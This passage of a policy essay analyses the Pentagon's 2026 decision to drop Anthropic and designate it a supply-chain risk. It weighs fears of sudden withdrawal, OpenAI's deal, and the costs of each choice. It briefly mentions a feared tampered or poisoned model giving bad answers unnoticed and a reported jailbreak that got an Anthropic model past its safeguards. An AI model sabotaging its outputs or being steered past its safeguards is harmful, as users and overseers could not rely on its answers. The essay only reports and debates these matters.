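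Officials accepted a planned disruption that was certain in order to avoid a sudden one that was only possible. Whether that is sensible depends on how likely a sudden loss is and what other models are available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planned replacement causes 1 unit of disruption and a sudden loss in combat causes 10. Removing the model is worthwhile if the chance of a sudden loss is above 10 percent. If the department has other approved models ready, a sudden loss might cause only 2 units of disruption, and the chance would have to be above 50 percent. The department was going to bring in those other models anyway, so having a backup would have required little extra.

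Backups offer less protection against sabotage, because a tampered model could give bad answers for some time before anyone noticed. Excluding Anthropic is the obvious remedy, but the department had less evidence for sabotage than for any other danger.

The phase-out exposed the military to the risk that officials feared. For months, troops in a war used a model from a company that Michael's memo called "hostile", after the government had given that company new reasons to resent it. Trump seems to have seen the problem, since his post threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out. Michael said in the later interview that the department had been "single-threaded" on one vendor and needed time to bring in others. That explains why the department kept using Claude, but it was also a good reason to postpone the confrontation until other vendors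 were ready.

### Anthropic's replies

Amodei agreed in his statement of 26 February that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He wrote that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations" or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. Its limits covered two broad areas of use, which the department knew about in advance, so a commander planning a mission would not need to ask the company.

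This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto over operations, provided that the limits were fixed. Anthropic takes no part in military decisions under a fixed rule, but it would if it granted exceptions one at a time. If Michael's account of the disputed phone call is right, the company may have been trying to be flexible and ended up asking for the operational role it said it didn't want.

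Amodei also argued that the limits reflected what Claude could safely do. In an email of 15 January, he told the department that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing how "these particular models behave", including how they fail, and not from second-guessing the military's expertise. He also said that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" at a private meeting on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said nothing about the model being insecure.

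Anthropic's objections were moral as well as technical. It said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Better engineering might one day resolve its concerns about the reliability of autonomous weapons, but it wouldn't remove the moral objection to mass surveillance. The department was therefore right that a private company's values were restricting lawful military work.

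Michael's own answer on surveillance was less convincing. He called the issue a red herring, pointed out that AI companies also buy databases and collect internet text on a huge scale, and said the department was "not the FBI". But AI companies don't have the government's powers over citizens, and the department oversees the NSA, one of the world's largest surveillance agencies.

Anthropic's last reply was to offer a smooth handover, which Amodei did both in public and in emails to Michael. The offer largely addressed the fear of a sudden withdrawal, but officials had to trust the company to keep its word, and by then they had little trust left. Michael had called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" on X (Fortune, *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026). In his risk memo, Michael wrote that Anthropic had begun as "a potentially manageable technical and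 business negotiation" and became an unacceptable threat as the talks went on, which suggests that the department might have tolerated the limits from a company it trusted.

### The threat to compel supply

Amodei and other critics think Hegseth contradicted himself by threatening both to exclude Anthropic as a risk and to force it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. Judge Rita Lin later took the contradiction as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur.

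The threats to make the company drop its limits and to exclude it are compatible if the danger was Anthropic's control over how the military used Claude. Either action would have ended that control.

The Pentagon's threat to force Anthropic to supply a model supports the department's complaint about control, but it undermines the claim that the department feared sabotage, which is the danger that supply-chain laws mainly address. An official who suspected the company of planning to poison its next model would hardly force it to supply one.

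Forcing Anthropic to comply might also have spared the department the work of replacing Claude. But Anthropic would probably have gone to court, and the military would have depended on unwilling engineers to build the next version. Hegseth did not carry out the threat.

### Why OpenAI's limits were acceptable

To many critics, the department's deal with OpenAI showed that limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons could not have been the real problem.

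OpenAI's limits mostly follow existing law and policy, so the department can accept them and reject Anthropic's without contradicting the principle Michael was defending.

The choice is harder to reconcile with the fear of interruption, because OpenAI's safety checks can block a request. Anthropic had less technical control. The monitoring software on Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score but could not intervene, and Anthropic could neither see the scores nor step in. Claude might still refuse a request because of its training, as OpenAI's models might. If officials had mainly feared that a supplier would stop their work, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried them at least as much as Anthropic's. They may have accepted it because they trusted OpenAI more, or because they no longer planned to rely on a single company.

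The department changed suppliers, but some employees at OpenAI share Anthropic's concerns. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer there, announced her resignation on 7 March and wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization had "deserved more deliberation than they got".

### Leaving without the designation

The department could have stopped buying from Anthropic without calling it a security risk. Before the deadline, Fortune described canceling the $200 million contract and issuing the designation as separate options and called the designation "more extreme". After the May hearing, Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, contrasted the department's use of a rarely invoked law with winding down the relationship "through ordinary procurement channels".

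The best argument for a ban, rather than just canceling Anthropic's contract, is that cancellation would have left Claude inside other companies' products, including Palantir's. The department could have asked each contractor to deliver its software without Claude, but it would have had to negotiate many separate changes and might have missed some uses. A single rule for all contractors is quicker and more thorough, though it did create paperwork.

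Rinehart, whose essay was published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, accepts half of the department's case. He calls it "a fine and reasonable first step" for the state, rather than a company's usage policy, to determine lawful military use. But he argues that the department may not then retaliate against a company for refusing the new deal. Most of the officials' arguments support only the first step. A commander's need for dependable software is a reason to buy from another company, but not to stop the General Services Administration or a housing agency from using Claude, as Trump's order did.

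Rinehart also criticizes the department's competence. It turned down joint research and testing with Anthropic while seeking broader rights to use the models with less testing, which he calls "a self-inflicted wound". If officials want to judge what a model can safely do, they need qualified people and adequate tests, and removing a supplier's limits doesn't provide either.

The speed of the ban needs its own justification. A deadline was useful because some offices were delaying in the hope of a settlement and might otherwise have kept Claude indefinitely. The war made a dependable supplier more important, but it also made replacing a tool in active use more dangerous. Officials have not publicly explained why Anthropic's answer on 27 February kept them from getting rival models ready before setting a removal date, especially since they kept using Claude for months.

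### Which decision caused which cost

Whether to leave Anthropic is a different question from whether to do it by designation and within six months. The costs also differ.

| Cost to the department | Decision mainly responsible |
|---|---|
| Getting rival models approved for classified networks | Neither, since this was already planned |
| Rebuilding workflows made for Claude and retraining their users | Leaving Anthropic |
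| Doing without later versions of Claude | Leaving Anthropic |
| Making the switch during a war, before the replacements were ready | The deadline |
| Contractors' searches, certificates and requests for payment | Mostly the designation |
| Defending two lawsuits | The designation and the February orders |
| Obstacles to buying Mythos for cyber defense | Mostly the designation |
| Suppliers' reluctance to voice doubts in public | The designation and the public attacks |

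An ordinary departure from Claude would also have required Palantir and a few other contractors to change their products, but companies that didn't use Claude in their defense work would have had much less to investigate. The loss of Mythos is more clearly a result of the ban. If the department had simply let its Claude agreement lapse, it could have bought Mythos a few months later to search its own networks for flaws.

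The department could have protected itself against losing a single supplier by using several, including Anthropic. Leaving the company freed officials from its red lines. The designation sped up the break, extended it to more contractors and warned other suppliers.

The warning appears to be at least partly deliberate. In October, Michael endorsed export controls as a way to keep AI companies in line, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026). By then he was also a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, responsible for its relations with the companies. He said that the government had learned that someone had jailbroken an Anthropic model (tricked it into ignoring its safeguards), that Anthropic had refused to pull the model back, and that the company was under export controls within two hours. If his account is accurate, it helps explain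 why officials still distrust Anthropic, but it can't justify a decision they had made months earlier.

Michael also said that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion, which goes further than the argument about dependence requires. Because the department has several other suppliers, it could buy a new Anthropic model for a task unrelated to the red lines and lose little if the company later withdrew it. The best-documented interruption of the military's access to an Anthropic model in 2026 came in June, when NSA staff lost Mythos following the export controls that Michael was praising.
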